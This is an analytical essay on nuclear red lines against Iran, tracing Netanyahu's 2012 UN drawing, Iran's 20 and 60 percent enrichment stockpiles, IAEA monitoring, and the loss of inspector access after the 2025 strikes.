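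| No more than a set stockpile | It follows the distance to a bomb more closely | Convert some of the stock, or dispute what counts |
| No assembled weapon | The weapon is what people fear, and the NPT forbids it | Make the parts and keep them separate |
| No nuclear test | Sensors around the world can detect one | Build weapons without testing |

Scholars of nuclear proliferation describe four weaknesses that a state can exploit in lines like these. A line is arbitrary if the ground just past it looks much like the ground just before it, so a state can step slightly past it and dare anyone to fight about it. A line is imprecise if the two sides can disagree about what counts as crossing it. It is incomplete if a state can reach the same capability by another route, and unverifiable if a state can cross it without anyone finding out. Most lines have several of these weaknesses to some degree.

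The strictest line, no enrichment at all, is hard to defend as a general rule. From 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. Iran answered that the NPT does not forbid enrichment and kept installing centrifuges. It could also point to Japan, whose enrichment programme the United States consented to in 1988, and to Brazil, whose navy runs an enrichment plant (Levite and Dalton, *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, 2026).

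An enrichment limit is easy to cross by a small step, and Pakistan took one in the 1980s. President Reagan had warned its ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, that American military aid would stop if Pakistan assembled or tested a nuclear device. In September 1984 Reagan wrote to Zia that enriching uranium above 5 percent would have the same consequences, and Zia promised not to do it. By June 1986 Pakistan had broken the promise and made enough highly enriched uranium for at least one bomb, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986), a secret memo to the White House. Kenneth Adelman, the agency's director, wanted Reagan to suspend arms sales. He wrote that more words without action would strengthen Zia's belief that "he can lie to us with impunity". But the United States was arming Afghan rebels through Pakistan and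 did not want to lose its help. The aid continued until 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

Pakistan also found the gap in a line against assembled weapons. In the early 1990s, Levite and Dalton write, it reportedly began to make nuclear weapons but kept the cores, warheads and delivery vehicles apart, which is known as being a "screwdriver turn" away from a bomb. American officials had tried to close this gap in advance. According to Adelman's memo, they had defined possessing a bomb to include having all the pieces ready for quick assembly. That definition covers more but is much harder to check, because somebody has to find the pieces.

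A nuclear test is far easier to detect, but a state can build weapons without one or call its test peaceful. In 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union found South Africa preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert, and both pressed it to stop. South Africa later built a handful of weapons in secret. India exploded a device in 1974, called it peaceful, and probably did not begin making weapons until the 1980s or early 1990s.

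Limits on stockpiles come closest to what breakout estimates measure, but no particular quantity stands out unless people agree on how much uranium it takes to make a bomb.

### "No weapon" and "no capability"

In September 2012 Obama told a reporter that "we're not going to accept Iran having a nuclear weapon", and called this a red line that he had stated many times. His critics thought he was promising to act too late. Mitt Romney, his Republican opponent in that year's election, set the line at a "nuclear weapons capability", and 74 senators took a similar position in a letter to Obama that December. Many people understood "capability" to mean having one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium, even without signs that Iran was building a bomb with it. Netanyahu wanted to stop Iran earlier still, before it had made any weapons-grade uranium.

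Hymans and Gratias (2013), in *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold*, traced the dispute to an assumption neither side had stated about whether having enough material for a bomb amounts to having one. They thought the answer depended on whether Iran would carry out a nuclear test.

Obama's line makes sense if Iran would want to test a bomb before relying on it, because a test is very hard to hide and American intelligence would probably see the preparations. But if Iran might build untested bombs in secret, other governments would have to treat it as a nuclear power once it had enough uranium for a bomb, without knowing whether it had built one.

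The historical record supports Obama's assumption. Of the ten states that have had nuclear weapons, Hymans and Gratias count only Israel as almost certain to have put them into service without a test. South Africa looks like another, but a good deal of circumstantial evidence suggests that it tested in secret in 1979. Many lists count Pakistan as a nuclear power from 1990, but its former president Pervez Musharraf said it had no operational weapons until about a year after its 1998 tests. North Korea's case shows why having enough material should not be counted as having a bomb. Two American administrations credited it with one or two weapons from the early 1990s because it seemed to have enough plutonium, but its first test, in 2006, fizzled.

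Israel did not need to test its bomb, for reasons that did not apply to Iran. France had reportedly shared data from its own tests. Israel had no nuclear-armed neighbour to deter, and its officials were good at keeping the secret. In 1969, President Nixon reached an understanding with Prime Minister Golda Meir that the United States would tolerate the Israeli bomb as long as Israel did not publicly acknowledge it. Iran's rival factions liked to boast about nuclear progress, and its armed forces routinely tested new missiles before deploying them. Hymans and Gratias concluded that a secret, untested Iranian arsenal was very unlikely.

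They admitted that they could not rule it out, and ten states is a small sample. Robert Gates, Obama's first defense secretary, had raised the opposing worry. If Iran's policy was to go right up to the threshold and stop, he asked, "how do you tell that they have not assembled?"

Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, objected to searching for a line at all. He argued that governments prefer indicators they can measure, and that this had drawn attention away from what Iran was trying to achieve. Japan, for example, has produced enough plutonium for thousands of bombs, but no government threatens to attack it, because few people think it is about to build them. But judgements about intentions are hard to write into a threat, and a government that distrusts Iran will not want to rely on them.

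### The speech of 27 September 2012

In *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York* (2012), Netanyahu compared a nuclear bomb to gunpowder and a fuse. The gunpowder was enriched uranium, which takes years to make in big plants with thousands of centrifuges. The fuse was the detonator, which Iran might make in under a year in a classroom-sized workshop that nobody could count on finding. Netanyahu argued that the line had to be drawn at enrichment because enrichment plants were the only nuclear installations that "we can definitely see and credibly target".

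Netanyahu drew his line at a step Israel could notice and act on, the growth of Iran's stockpile of 20 percent enriched uranium, even though that stockpile was much less dangerous than a bomb. He also had grounds to doubt that intelligence agencies would spot the later steps. For more than two years, he said, they had not known that Iran was building Fordow, a large enrichment plant under a mountain near the city of Qom.

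The argument about testing only partly applies to Netanyahu, because Hymans and Gratias asked when Iran should count as a nuclear power, while he asked "at what stage can we no longer stop Iran from getting the bomb". A test comes too late to mark that stage, since a state that is ready to test already has a device and is far riskier to attack.

The United States could also wait longer than Israel because it had bombs designed for deeply buried targets, while Israel had nothing comparable to use against Fordow. As Iran moved more of its enrichment there, Israel would lose the ability to stop it while the United States still had time to act. In 2012, each leader therefore seemed to have chosen a line that his own air force could enforce.

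Netanyahu then held up a drawing of a round bomb with a lit fuse and described three stages of enrichment. Iran first had to make enough low-enriched uranium, then enough medium-enriched uranium, and finally enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. He said Iran had finished the first stage and was "well into the second". At its current rate, it would finish the second by the next spring, or by summer at the latest, and would then need only a few months or weeks for the third. He drew his line across the bomb in red marker, before the end of the second stage.

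Netanyahu did not say what would happen if Iran crossed the line. Robinson, Diehl and Pack write in *Crossing the Red Line* that the threat of military action was only implied. He spoke of the need for "a clear red line" as if other countries might join in drawing it, and said that Israel was discussing the question with the United States. He seems to have been speaking to Washington at least as much as to Tehran.

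Netanyahu placed the line at the end of the second stage, but he also described it as the point where Iran would be "a few months away or a few weeks away" from enough uranium for a weapon. The two descriptions do not quite match. Two weeks later, Singh (2012), in *Defining Our Red Lines*, cited a new estimate from the Institute for Science and International Security that Iran could produce that much uranium in as little as two to four months. By the second description, Iran had arguably crossed the line already.

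### What the 90 percent on the bomb meant

The drawing was marked at 70 percent and 90 percent, with the red line at 90. Many viewers knew that weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent enriched, and some reasonably concluded that Netanyahu would tolerate any enrichment below that, which was nearly the opposite of what he meant.

*Bibi's Bomb* (2012), an anonymous post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, explained that the figures were shares of the enrichment work, which is about 70 percent complete at 5 percent enrichment and 90 percent complete at 20 percent. The 90 percent on the bomb therefore stood for enough uranium enriched to 20 percent to make one weapon after further enrichment.

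Netanyahu's 2012 line limited the amount of 20 percent enriched uranium that Iran could collect. Levite and Dalton describe the line as an enrichment level of 20 percent, but Iran had reached that level in 2010, more than two years before the speech.

Netanyahu gave no figure in kilograms, so others supplied several. According to Hymans and Gratias, Israeli officials let it be known that the line was 240 kg. An Israeli journalist wrote 260 kg, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison later used 250 kg. In *Netanyahu's Iran Nuclear Timeline*, Kimball, Thielmann and Davenport (2012) checked the timetable against the IAEA's figures. Iran had 91.4 kg in August 2012 and was producing 14.8 kg a month. If it kept all of that, it would have about 225 kg in May 2013, which they took to be enough for one bomb. At that rate it would reach 240 kg in June and 260 kg in late July. Netanyahu's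 "by next spring, at most by next summer" fairly described this range.

These weights are for uranium hexafluoride gas, which is only about two thirds uranium by weight. The 240 kg would have contained around 162 kg of uranium, including around 32 kg of uranium-235. The excess over the 25 kg in a significant quantity allows for uranium-235 lost in the waste. Hymans and Gratias estimate that Iran would have needed another one to two months to turn the 240 kg into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

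The lowest and highest figures differed by 35 kg, more than two months of Iranian production, which matters if Iran wanted to stop just short of the line. The Arms Control Wonk post still found a sensible idea behind the drawing. Iran had built up a large stock of 5 percent uranium and then started enriching it to 20 percent. Netanyahu expected it to take the next step in the same way, and wanted a recognisable line in place before it did. One bomb's worth of material was more recognisable than most quantities, even if people disagreed about how many kilograms that was.

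### Whether red lines prevent war

Netanyahu told the General Assembly that "red lines don't lead to war; red lines prevent war." Singh, a scholar at the Washington Institute, similarly argued that red lines are meant to help diplomacy and avoid conflict. Wars can start because one side misjudges what the other will put up with, and a clear warning makes that mistake less likely.

Netanyahu's historical examples vary in strength. He cited President Kennedy's line in the Cuban missile crisis, but when Kennedy warned the Soviet Union in September 1962 against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, Soviet leaders had already decided to send them, and they went ahead. The crisis ended after a naval blockade and a bargain in which Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. NATO's promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all is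 a better example, though nobody can show that the Soviet Union would otherwise have attacked. Netanyahu also named Nazi Germany in the 1930s and Iraq before its invasion of Kuwait in 1990, but in both cases he was guessing what a line would have achieved.

Netanyahu's most relevant example involved Iran. Earlier in 2012 Iran had threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz, and it backed off after the United States warned it not to. But Iran had another reason to hold back, because closing the strait would have cut off most of its own oil exports. Closing a strait or invading a country also crosses one of Schelling's limits of kind, because the act has either happened or not, whereas a stock of uranium grows gradually, by half a kilogram a day.

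For a red line like Netanyahu's to prevent a war, Iran had to know roughly where the line was, believe that Israel or the United States would enforce it, and expect to be safe if it stopped short. Netanyahu did least to meet the last condition. He said a red line would give sanctions and diplomacy more time to make Iran dismantle its programme altogether, which gave Iran no promise of being left alone.

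Kimball and colleagues at the Arms Control Association thought the line would be "a tripwire for a war" that would probably lead Iran to pursue the bomb openly. They also thought that Netanyahu had assumed one worst case after another. To turn its 20 percent uranium into a weapon, Iran would have to expel the inspectors, which would alert everyone, and it would get only a single bomb. The six powers negotiating with Iran did not think it had decided to build nuclear weapons. Bombing would set the programme back for a while and might lead Iran to decide to build them. The Arms Control Wonk post went further and gave bombing basically no chance of stopping the programme.

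Netanyahu mostly described what would happen if Iran respected the line, while his critics mostly described what would happen if Iran crossed it. Both could be right, since a line could lower the chance of war in the first case and raise it in the second. Which effect was larger depended on how likely Iran was to stop, which nobody knew in the autumn of 2012.

### What Iran did with its 20 percent uranium

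Iran never reached the line. Its stock of 20 percent uranium gas rose from 91 kg in August 2012 to about 135 kg in November and 167 kg in February 2013, according to the IAEA's quarterly figures. It then grew much more slowly, to about 182 kg in May, 186 kg in August and just under 200 kg in November. If Iran had kept everything it made at the 2012 rate, it would have had more than 300 kg by then.

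Iran was still enriching to 20 percent, but it stayed below the line by converting part of the output into uranium oxide, which is used to make fuel for its research reactor in Tehran. The oxide does not count towards a stock of gas, and Iran could not enrich it further without converting it back to gas.

Netanyahu took credit for this when he returned to the UN in October 2013. He said that Iran had been careful not to cross his line but was getting ready to rush over it at a time of its choosing (Netanyahu, 2013, *Prime Minister Netanyahu’s Speech at the United Nations General Assembly, 2013*).

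The timing gives his claim some support. The stock grew at nearly the full rate just after the speech and levelled off as it neared the figures in the Israeli press. The reactor's need for fuel does not by itself explain why growth slowed there. But Iran had begun converting the gas before the speech, and the Arms Control Wonk post points out that the stock shrank slightly between May and August 2012. Most likely, Iran already had a use for the oxide and found it convenient to make more when a larger stock of gas might have provoked an attack.

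Meanwhile, Iran expanded the parts of its programme that the line did not cover. It installed thousands more centrifuges, including about 1,000 of the newer IR-2ms, and its stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing. Because the line was incomplete, Iran could shorten its breakout time without adding to the stockpile that Netanyahu had told the world to watch.

On 24 November 2013 Iran and the six powers signed an interim deal in Geneva. Iran agreed to stop enriching above 5 percent and, within six months, to dilute all its 20 percent gas or convert it to oxide. In return it got about $7 billion in sanctions relief. Iran had finished diluting and converting the gas by July 2014.

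Netanyahu called the deal a "historic mistake", but Allison (2013), in *Did Obama best Bibi's red line?*, thought Netanyahu should have welcomed it by his own measure. Netanyahu's red line had allowed Iran about 240 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, and the deal cut that amount to zero. The remaining uranium was enriched to 5 percent at most, which left Iran with 30 percent of the work needed to reach weapons-grade uranium, instead of 10 percent.

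Allison is right about the drawing, but Netanyahu had always wanted more than it showed. In his 2013 speech he had called for Iran to stop all enrichment, remove its enriched uranium from the country, dismantle Fordow and the advanced centrifuges, and stop work on a reactor that could produce plutonium. The interim deal let Iran keep its centrifuges and continue enriching to 5 percent. Netanyahu complained that the world's leading powers had accepted Iranian enrichment for the first time, and had loosened sanctions in exchange for concessions that Iran could reverse within weeks.

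Breakout estimates partly support him. Even in April 2015, with all the 20 percent gas gone, the White House put breakout time at only two to three months, hardly longer than the estimate Singh had cited in October 2012. The interim deal had moved Iran far back from the line if the line was the end of the second stage, but Iran was still over it if the line was being "a few months away" from a bomb's worth of uranium.

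### What the line can explain

The red line may help explain why Iran's stock of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent stayed below 240 kg in 2013, but it cannot explain why Iran gave up the whole stock, since Iran could have kept 200 kg indefinitely without crossing the line.

Sanctions are a better explanation for that. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, American banking sanctions deterred other customers, and Iran's exports fell by about half. Netanyahu told the General Assembly that sanctions had hit Iran's economy hard but had not stopped the nuclear programme. They didn't stop it in 2013 either, but they gave Iran a reason to bargain for relief.

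Diplomacy made the bargain possible. American and Iranian officials had been meeting secretly in Oman, and in June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get sanctions eased. The United States also dropped its earlier demand that Iran stop all enrichment, which Iran had always refused. Without that concession, sanctions might have kept hurting Iran for years without producing an agreement.

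Fear of an Israeli attack probably helped indirectly, since European governments had reason to accept an oil embargo if they thought the alternative was war. But this fear was older than Netanyahu's speech, and the sanctions that did most of the damage were already in force when he gave it. His drawing seems to have done little more than give people a convenient way to talk about a danger they already believed in.

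### Lines that nobody enforces

A government that declares a red line threatens the other side's programme but also risks its own reputation. The American Interest's *Why Red Lines Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* (2012) argued this eight weeks before the UN speech. Israel, the United States and others had already drawn several lines for Iran and moved them over time. The article said that constantly shifting the lines "gravely corrodes the credibility of those who set them" with Iran, the Gulf states and other onlookers.

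Obama soon had this problem in Syria. In August 2012 he said that the red line would be "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moving around or being used in the country's civil war. A year later an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States blamed the Syrian government. Obama announced that he had decided to strike, then asked Congress for approval, which it looked unlikely to give. Russia proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons instead, and Syria gave up some 1,300 tons of chemicals. Air strikes would hardly have removed as much, but Syria had kept some of its capability, and its forces used sarin again in 2017. For many people "red line" came to mean a threat that a president would not carry out.

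What Iran's leaders learned from this is less clear. They agreed to give up their 20 percent gas less than three months after Obama held back in Syria, so his retreat did not make them refuse every concession. They may have thought he would treat an Iranian bomb differently, or cared more about the sanctions than the threat.

After 2019 Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20 percent and then went to 60, passing the 2012 limit on any reading of it, but Israel did not enforce its line at the time. Levite and Dalton note that Israeli officials agonised over an attack and put it off until June 2025. They consider this typical, because leaders hope that more information will settle the matter and fear that an attack would only delay the bomb and make the other side more determined to build it. A leader who draws a line years ahead is promising how he, or his successor, will weigh those risks later.

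A leader can avoid being caught failing to enforce a red line by keeping it vague. *A Redline for Iran?*, by Brewer and Miller, recounts that when Iran's programme was expanding again under President Biden, his envoy, Robert Malley, warned that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran got "too close for comfort". The warning named no amount of uranium, so nobody could accuse Biden of ignoring a line at 240 kg, and Iran could not stop at 200 kg and feel safe. But Iran also could not tell how close was too close, and such a vague warning gives a state little reason to stop at any particular point.

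## Watching the line, and what happens just below it

In 2012 and 2013, Israel, Iran and the analysts who argued over Netanyahu's red line all used the same figures for Iran's uranium, because they got them from the IAEA. The agency kept reporting these figures as Iran passed one enrichment level after another from 2019 to 2025. The IAEA has not been able to measure the stockpile since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

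### How a measurement becomes public

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists 22 nuclear facilities that Iran has declared, plus one other location in Tehran where it uses nuclear material. Four of the facilities are enrichment plants: two at Natanz, one at Fordow and one at Isfahan. Iran must give the agency the design of each plant and an account of the nuclear material there, and let inspectors check both.

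To check a plant's uranium, inspectors start from the last verified stock, add what the plant has made or received, subtract what it has used or shipped, and compare the result with what they find. They weigh the cylinders of uranium gas and measure the enrichment level, either by reading the radiation that comes through the cylinder wall or by sending a sample to a laboratory. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material between visits. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and a laboratory can find single particles of uranium on the cloths and measure the enrichment of each.

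Part of each published figure is usually an estimate, even though the figures look exact. The IAEA says Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from what Iran had told it and how the plants had been running.

Every three months the agency's director general reports the results to its 35-country board. The reports are confidential at first, but their contents soon become public. Reuters described the report of 13 November 2026 on the day the agency circulated it. The board released the report of 4 June 2026 on 10 June, after the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) had already published its own analysis. Governments quote the figures in speeches, and think tanks convert them into the number of bombs the material could make.

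The reports were useful to Iran too. In their study of states that stop just short of a bomb, Levite and Dalton warn that such a state can use the IAEA to document its progress while it follows the inspection rules. When Iran wanted the world to know it could enrich uranium to 60 percent, a report from inspectors was more convincing than a statement from Tehran. Because Iran's opponents trusted the same reports, the two sides could argue about what 60 percent meant without also arguing about whether Iran had reached it, but they never had that kind of agreement on breakout time.

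The agency's routine work covers only nuclear material. Levite and Dalton list four other things a state needs for a usable arsenal: a working warhead, a way to deliver it, armed forces trained to handle it, and a strategy. No international body has a standing mandate to inspect any of these, which is one reason the public debate has focused so much on uranium.

### Detection has to be faster than breakout

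A red line on enrichment is enforceable only if other governments can find out that Iran has crossed it while they can still do something. In rough terms:

time to detect + time to decide and act < breakout time

The 2015 deal was meant to keep breakout time at a year. By December 2021, Brewer and Miller thought it was probably as short as a month and still shrinking. By May 2025, the official American estimate was under a week.

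Detection time did not shrink along with breakout time. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). A month's delay hardly matters if breakout takes a year, but if it takes a week, inspectors could meet their target and still report the diversion three weeks after Iran had finished.

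That comparison is a little too harsh. Inspectors could visit more often than once a month, and American and Israeli intelligence agencies were also watching. Iran would still have had to build the bomb. But governments would then have had to find a small amount of uranium that Iran could have moved anywhere, which is much harder than watching an enrichment plant.

The quality of inspections affects where a government can draw its line. If it expects to learn of a violation within days, it can draw the line close to the point of building a bomb. If it expects to wait months, it has to draw the line earlier, when the other state has done less and an attack is harder to justify.

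### The 84 percent particles

In January 2023 inspectors took wipe samples at Fordow, where Iran was then enriching uranium to 60 percent. The laboratory found particles enriched to 83.7 percent. Bloomberg reported the finding on 19 February, before the IAEA had reported to its board. Most of the coverage rounded the figure to 84 percent.

A particle like this shows that some uranium in the plant reached that level, but not how much, for how long, or whether anyone intended it. Iran said enrichment levels might have fluctuated by accident, either when it began making 60 percent uranium at Fordow in November 2022 or when its operators changed a gas cylinder. Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said inspectors had found no stock of uranium at the higher level.

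There were still reasons to be suspicious. The day before the sampling, inspectors on an unannounced visit had discovered that Iran had made an undeclared change to how it ran some of the centrifuges at Fordow. A deniable test of whether the plant could reach 90 percent might also leave much the same traces as an accident.

At the end of May the agency wrote that the evidence was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no more questions for now. Netanyahu accused it of giving in to Iranian pressure. The evidence doesn't rule out a test, but an accident seems more likely, since a few particles are useless for a bomb and Iran knew that inspectors took samples there.

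The result became public after about four weeks, and the IAEA took four months to settle on an assessment. On 28 February, the same day the agency reported the particles to its board, a senior Pentagon official told Congress that Iran could make one bomb's worth of material in about 12 days. Explaining the particles took much longer than detecting a missing cylinder would have. But anyone who had drawn a line at 80 percent would have had to decide whether to go to war over an ambiguous laboratory result long before the experts had finished discussing it.

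### Six years of steps

Iran began its advance a year after the United States left the nuclear deal. It took most of the steps soon after an event it could cite as a provocation.

| Date | Iran's step | What had happened before it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Passes the deal's stockpile cap, then its 3.67 percent enrichment cap | The United States left the deal and tightened oil sanctions |
| January 2021 | Enriches to 20 percent at Fordow | Assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist |
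| February 2021 | Ends the extra inspections it had accepted under the deal | The United States kept its sanctions in place |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60 percent at Natanz | An explosion damaged the Natanz plant |
| November 2022 | Enriches to 60 percent at Fordow as well | The IAEA's board censured Iran |
| December 2024 | Makes 60 percent uranium much faster at Fordow, by starting from 20 percent | The board censured Iran again |

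After April 2021, Iran stopped raising its enrichment level and built up its stock of 60 percent uranium instead. The IAEA reports the size of that stock every quarter, and dividing the mass of uranium-235 in it by 25 kg gives the number of significant quantities.

| Date | Uranium enriched to 60 percent | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 2.4 kg | 0.1 |
| May 2022 | 43.1 kg | 1.0 |
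| May 2023 | 114.1 kg | 2.7 |
| May 2024 | 142.1 kg | 3.4 |
| February 2025 | 274.8 kg | 6.6 |
| May 2025 | 408.6 kg | 9.8 |
| 13 June 2025 | 440.9 kg | 10.6 |

The stock grew slowly in the year to May 2024, partly because Iran cut production in mid-2023, around the time of quiet talks with the United States, and later diluted some of the material. After December 2024 it grew very quickly. In the last four weeks before the bombing, Iran added about 1.2 kg a day, enough for another significant quantity every five weeks. Much of the added material came from Iran's 20 percent uranium, which fell from about 750 kg in May 2024 to 184 kg in June 2025.

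Iran crossed Netanyahu's 2012 red line in the winter of 2021-22, when he was leader of the opposition, and hardly anyone noted the date. The line was 240 kg of gas enriched to 20 percent, which contains about 162 kg of uranium. Iran's stock of uranium at that level rose from about 114 kg in November 2021 to 182 kg the following February.

By 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium of all kinds, nearly fifty times what the deal had allowed.

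### Why no single step brought an attack

Israel did act against the programme in these years. It was widely believed to be behind the killing of Fakhrizadeh and the explosion at Natanz, and Iran cited both as reasons to advance the programme further. But neither Israel nor the United States openly bombed an enrichment plant before June 2025.

The United States came close to seriously considering an attack at least once. In November 2020 the IAEA reported that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was about 12 times the deal's limit, and President Trump asked his advisers about striking. According to press reports, they talked him out of it by warning that a strike could lead to a wider war in his last weeks in office. Iran later began enriching to 60 percent while diplomats in Vienna were trying to revive the deal, and an attack would have ended the talks.

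There is also a more general reason, which some invented numbers make clearer. Suppose Israel judges that an Iranian bomb would do it 300 units of harm, and that a war to prevent the bomb would do it 100. If Iran could jump straight to a bomb, Israel would be better off attacking. But suppose Iran gets there in ten steps, each of which does Israel 30 units of harm. No single step justifies a war, since 30 is less than 100, although all ten together do three times as much harm as the war would.

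An Israeli planner who foresaw this would attack at the start, unless he thought Iran might stop. If Iran stopped after three steps, the damage would be 90 and waiting would have been the better choice. Iran gave its opponents some reason to think it might stop by announcing most of its steps in advance, calling them reversible, and sometimes slowing down. After each step, a government could tell itself that the next one was the one to worry about.

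Attacking Iran was also more dangerous in some years than in others. In *Blocking the Breakout*, published by JINSA, a Washington think tank that favours close military ties with Israel, Noronha (2024) wrote that Iran was relying on Hezbollah, its ally in Lebanon, which had a large arsenal aimed at Israel, and on Russian-made air defences. Within months of that paper, Israel had badly weakened both. This makes it hard to tell how much the attack of June 2025 was due to Iran's stockpile and how much to the lower risk of attacking.

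### Stopping at 60

Noronha distinguished between going up, which meant enriching to a higher level, and going sideways, which meant making more uranium at 5, 20 or 60 percent. The only prominent higher level left was 90 percent. He thought Iran had a great deal of room to go sideways, which would cause little more than "consternation" in the West, but very little room to go up. Israeli officials had indicated in June 2023 that they would treat 90 percent as a red line and that Iran knew it.

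Iran gave up little by respecting this limit. Going from 60 to 90 percent takes so little enrichment work that holding back added only a few days to any future breakout, while the growing stock raised the number of bombs Iran could make from none to about ten. An announcement that Iran had reached 90 percent would have made headlines everywhere, but the stock at 60 percent grew to 400 kilograms gradually, with no single kilogram seeming very different from the one before.

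A red line at a round number can hold without preventing the danger it was meant to prevent. No one has shown that Iran accumulated any uranium enriched above 60 percent, so it may well have been deterred from crossing 90. But the danger that had made people care about 90 percent kept growing while Iran stayed below it. The restraint did not keep Iran safe either, since Israel bombed it while it was still enriching to 60 percent.

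### Proposals for a new line

In 2021 Brewer and Miller urged the Biden administration to work out which Iranian advances were unacceptable and worth threatening force to prevent. Every president since George W. Bush had kept "all options" open without needing to say what would trigger military action, because Iran was many months or years from having the material for a bomb. With breakout time down to about a month, they thought a president could no longer leave this unsaid. They expected Iran would still need a year or two to build a weapon it could deliver by missile.

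Biden had promised in June of that year that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon "on my watch". Like Obama, he drew the line at the weapon itself, and he left open what he would do about anything short of one.

Noronha's proposal came almost three years later, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken estimated breakout time at one or two weeks. Noronha wanted the United States to announce a "firm but not overly precise" line, but only after taking military action against other Iranian provocations to show that it meant what it said. He also wanted Congress to authorise force beforehand and allies to promise their support. Officials could privately keep a more exact line, so that they would notice if they were getting used to things they had once called intolerable.

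He was frank about the drawbacks, which help explain why officials kept avoiding a public line:

- It seems to permit everything below it. A line at 90 percent would tell Iran that 60 was tolerable, and would annoy the United Arab Emirates, which gave up enrichment altogether in its own agreement with Washington.
- It commits the government that draws it, perhaps at a moment when its forces are busy with another war.
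- Iran could exploit any difference between the lines that Washington, Jerusalem and the European capitals chose.

Noronha wrote that a red line should leave enough time to detect a violation and respond, but he also named 90 percent enrichment as the next logical red line, while admitting that it left little margin for error. With breakout time at a week or two, it left almost none. A limit on Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium would have left more, and he did suggest that decision-makers consider how many bombs' worth was too much. But no particular number of bombs stands out as an obvious limit, and Iran already had enough material for three.

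Leaving the line imprecise would serve Noronha's aim of denying Iran a safe place just below it. But like Malley's "too close for comfort", an imprecise line would be a vague warning, and Iran had learned over twenty years of vague warnings that it could usually go a little further.

### What it means to be at the threshold

By 2025 officials in several countries were calling Iran a "threshold state". In a study published in July 2026, Levite and Dalton try to define the phrase. They use it for a state that could have at least one nuclear device within about three to six months of deciding to build it, and that has deliberately put itself in this position.

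Levite and Dalton place the threshold on a longer scale. A country with a large civilian industry and no thought of weapons may be more than two years from a bomb. One that has deliberately kept the option open is more than six months away. Some states beyond the threshold have made the parts for a device and need weeks to finish it, and others further along need only hours or days.

Staying just below the threshold has advantages for a state. The NPT forbids states like Iran to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons but doesn't define manufacturing, and some of the states that negotiated it wanted to keep a weapons option for emergencies. A threshold state can bargain over its restraint, warn others that it will build a bomb if they attack, and put off a decision its leaders may disagree about. Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic agency, advertised this position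 on television in February 2024. He compared a bomb to a car and said Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, each for its own purpose.

This position is also hard to hold. The warning works only if other governments believe that the state will stay below the line as long as they leave it alone. They may attack if they think it is about to cross, and can ignore the warning if they think it never will. Levite and Dalton suggest that Iran's leaders could reasonably conclude from the attacks of 2025 and 2026 that stopping short of a bomb had left them exposed.

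Applying the definition to Iran shows that, by this stage, enrichment does little to determine how close a state is to the threshold. In 2022 the United States estimated that Iran needed about a year to build a device, which put it short of the threshold on Levite and Dalton's scale. General Milley's 2023 estimate of "several months" put it at or close to the threshold. Neither placement depends on what Iran's centrifuges were doing. Although the definition is clear enough on paper, Levite and Dalton accept that well-informed experts acting in good faith can disagree about how close a state is. They list the search for clear and objective measures among the questions that governments still have to answer.

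### Losing the measurement

Outsiders lost sight of parts of Iran's nuclear programme in stages. When Iran ended the extra inspections in February 2021, the IAEA lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges, and it has not been able to count Iran's centrifuges since. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. Inspectors still went to the enrichment plants, and Grossi told the board in November 2024 that Natanz and Fordow were under regular inspections (IAEA, 2024). So the figures for enriched uranium stayed fairly reliable, but outsiders had to guess at much of the rest of the programme.

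The agency stopped its inspections on 13 June 2025, when the bombing started, and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. By the end of July the agency was reminding Iran that a check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue under the one-month target.

Three attempts to restore access have failed since then. In September 2025 Grossi and Araghchi, by then Iran's foreign minister, agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Inspectors returned to sites that had not been bombed, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November after the board passed a resolution demanding information about its uranium. Talks continued until the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum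 on ending the war, and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. At the UN Security Council in October, he was still asking for immediate access.

At the board's meeting in November 2026, Grossi reported that the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. They complained that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the highly enriched uranium, which means an unbroken record of where the material is and who has touched it. Once that record breaks, inspectors have to find and measure everything again.

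Inspectors have never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex where Iran also stored uranium enriched to 60 percent. In November 2026 the agency wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status, or whether it held any nuclear material. Early that year, the agency had offered to look at the design papers in Tehran instead of visiting, but Iran did not arrange that.

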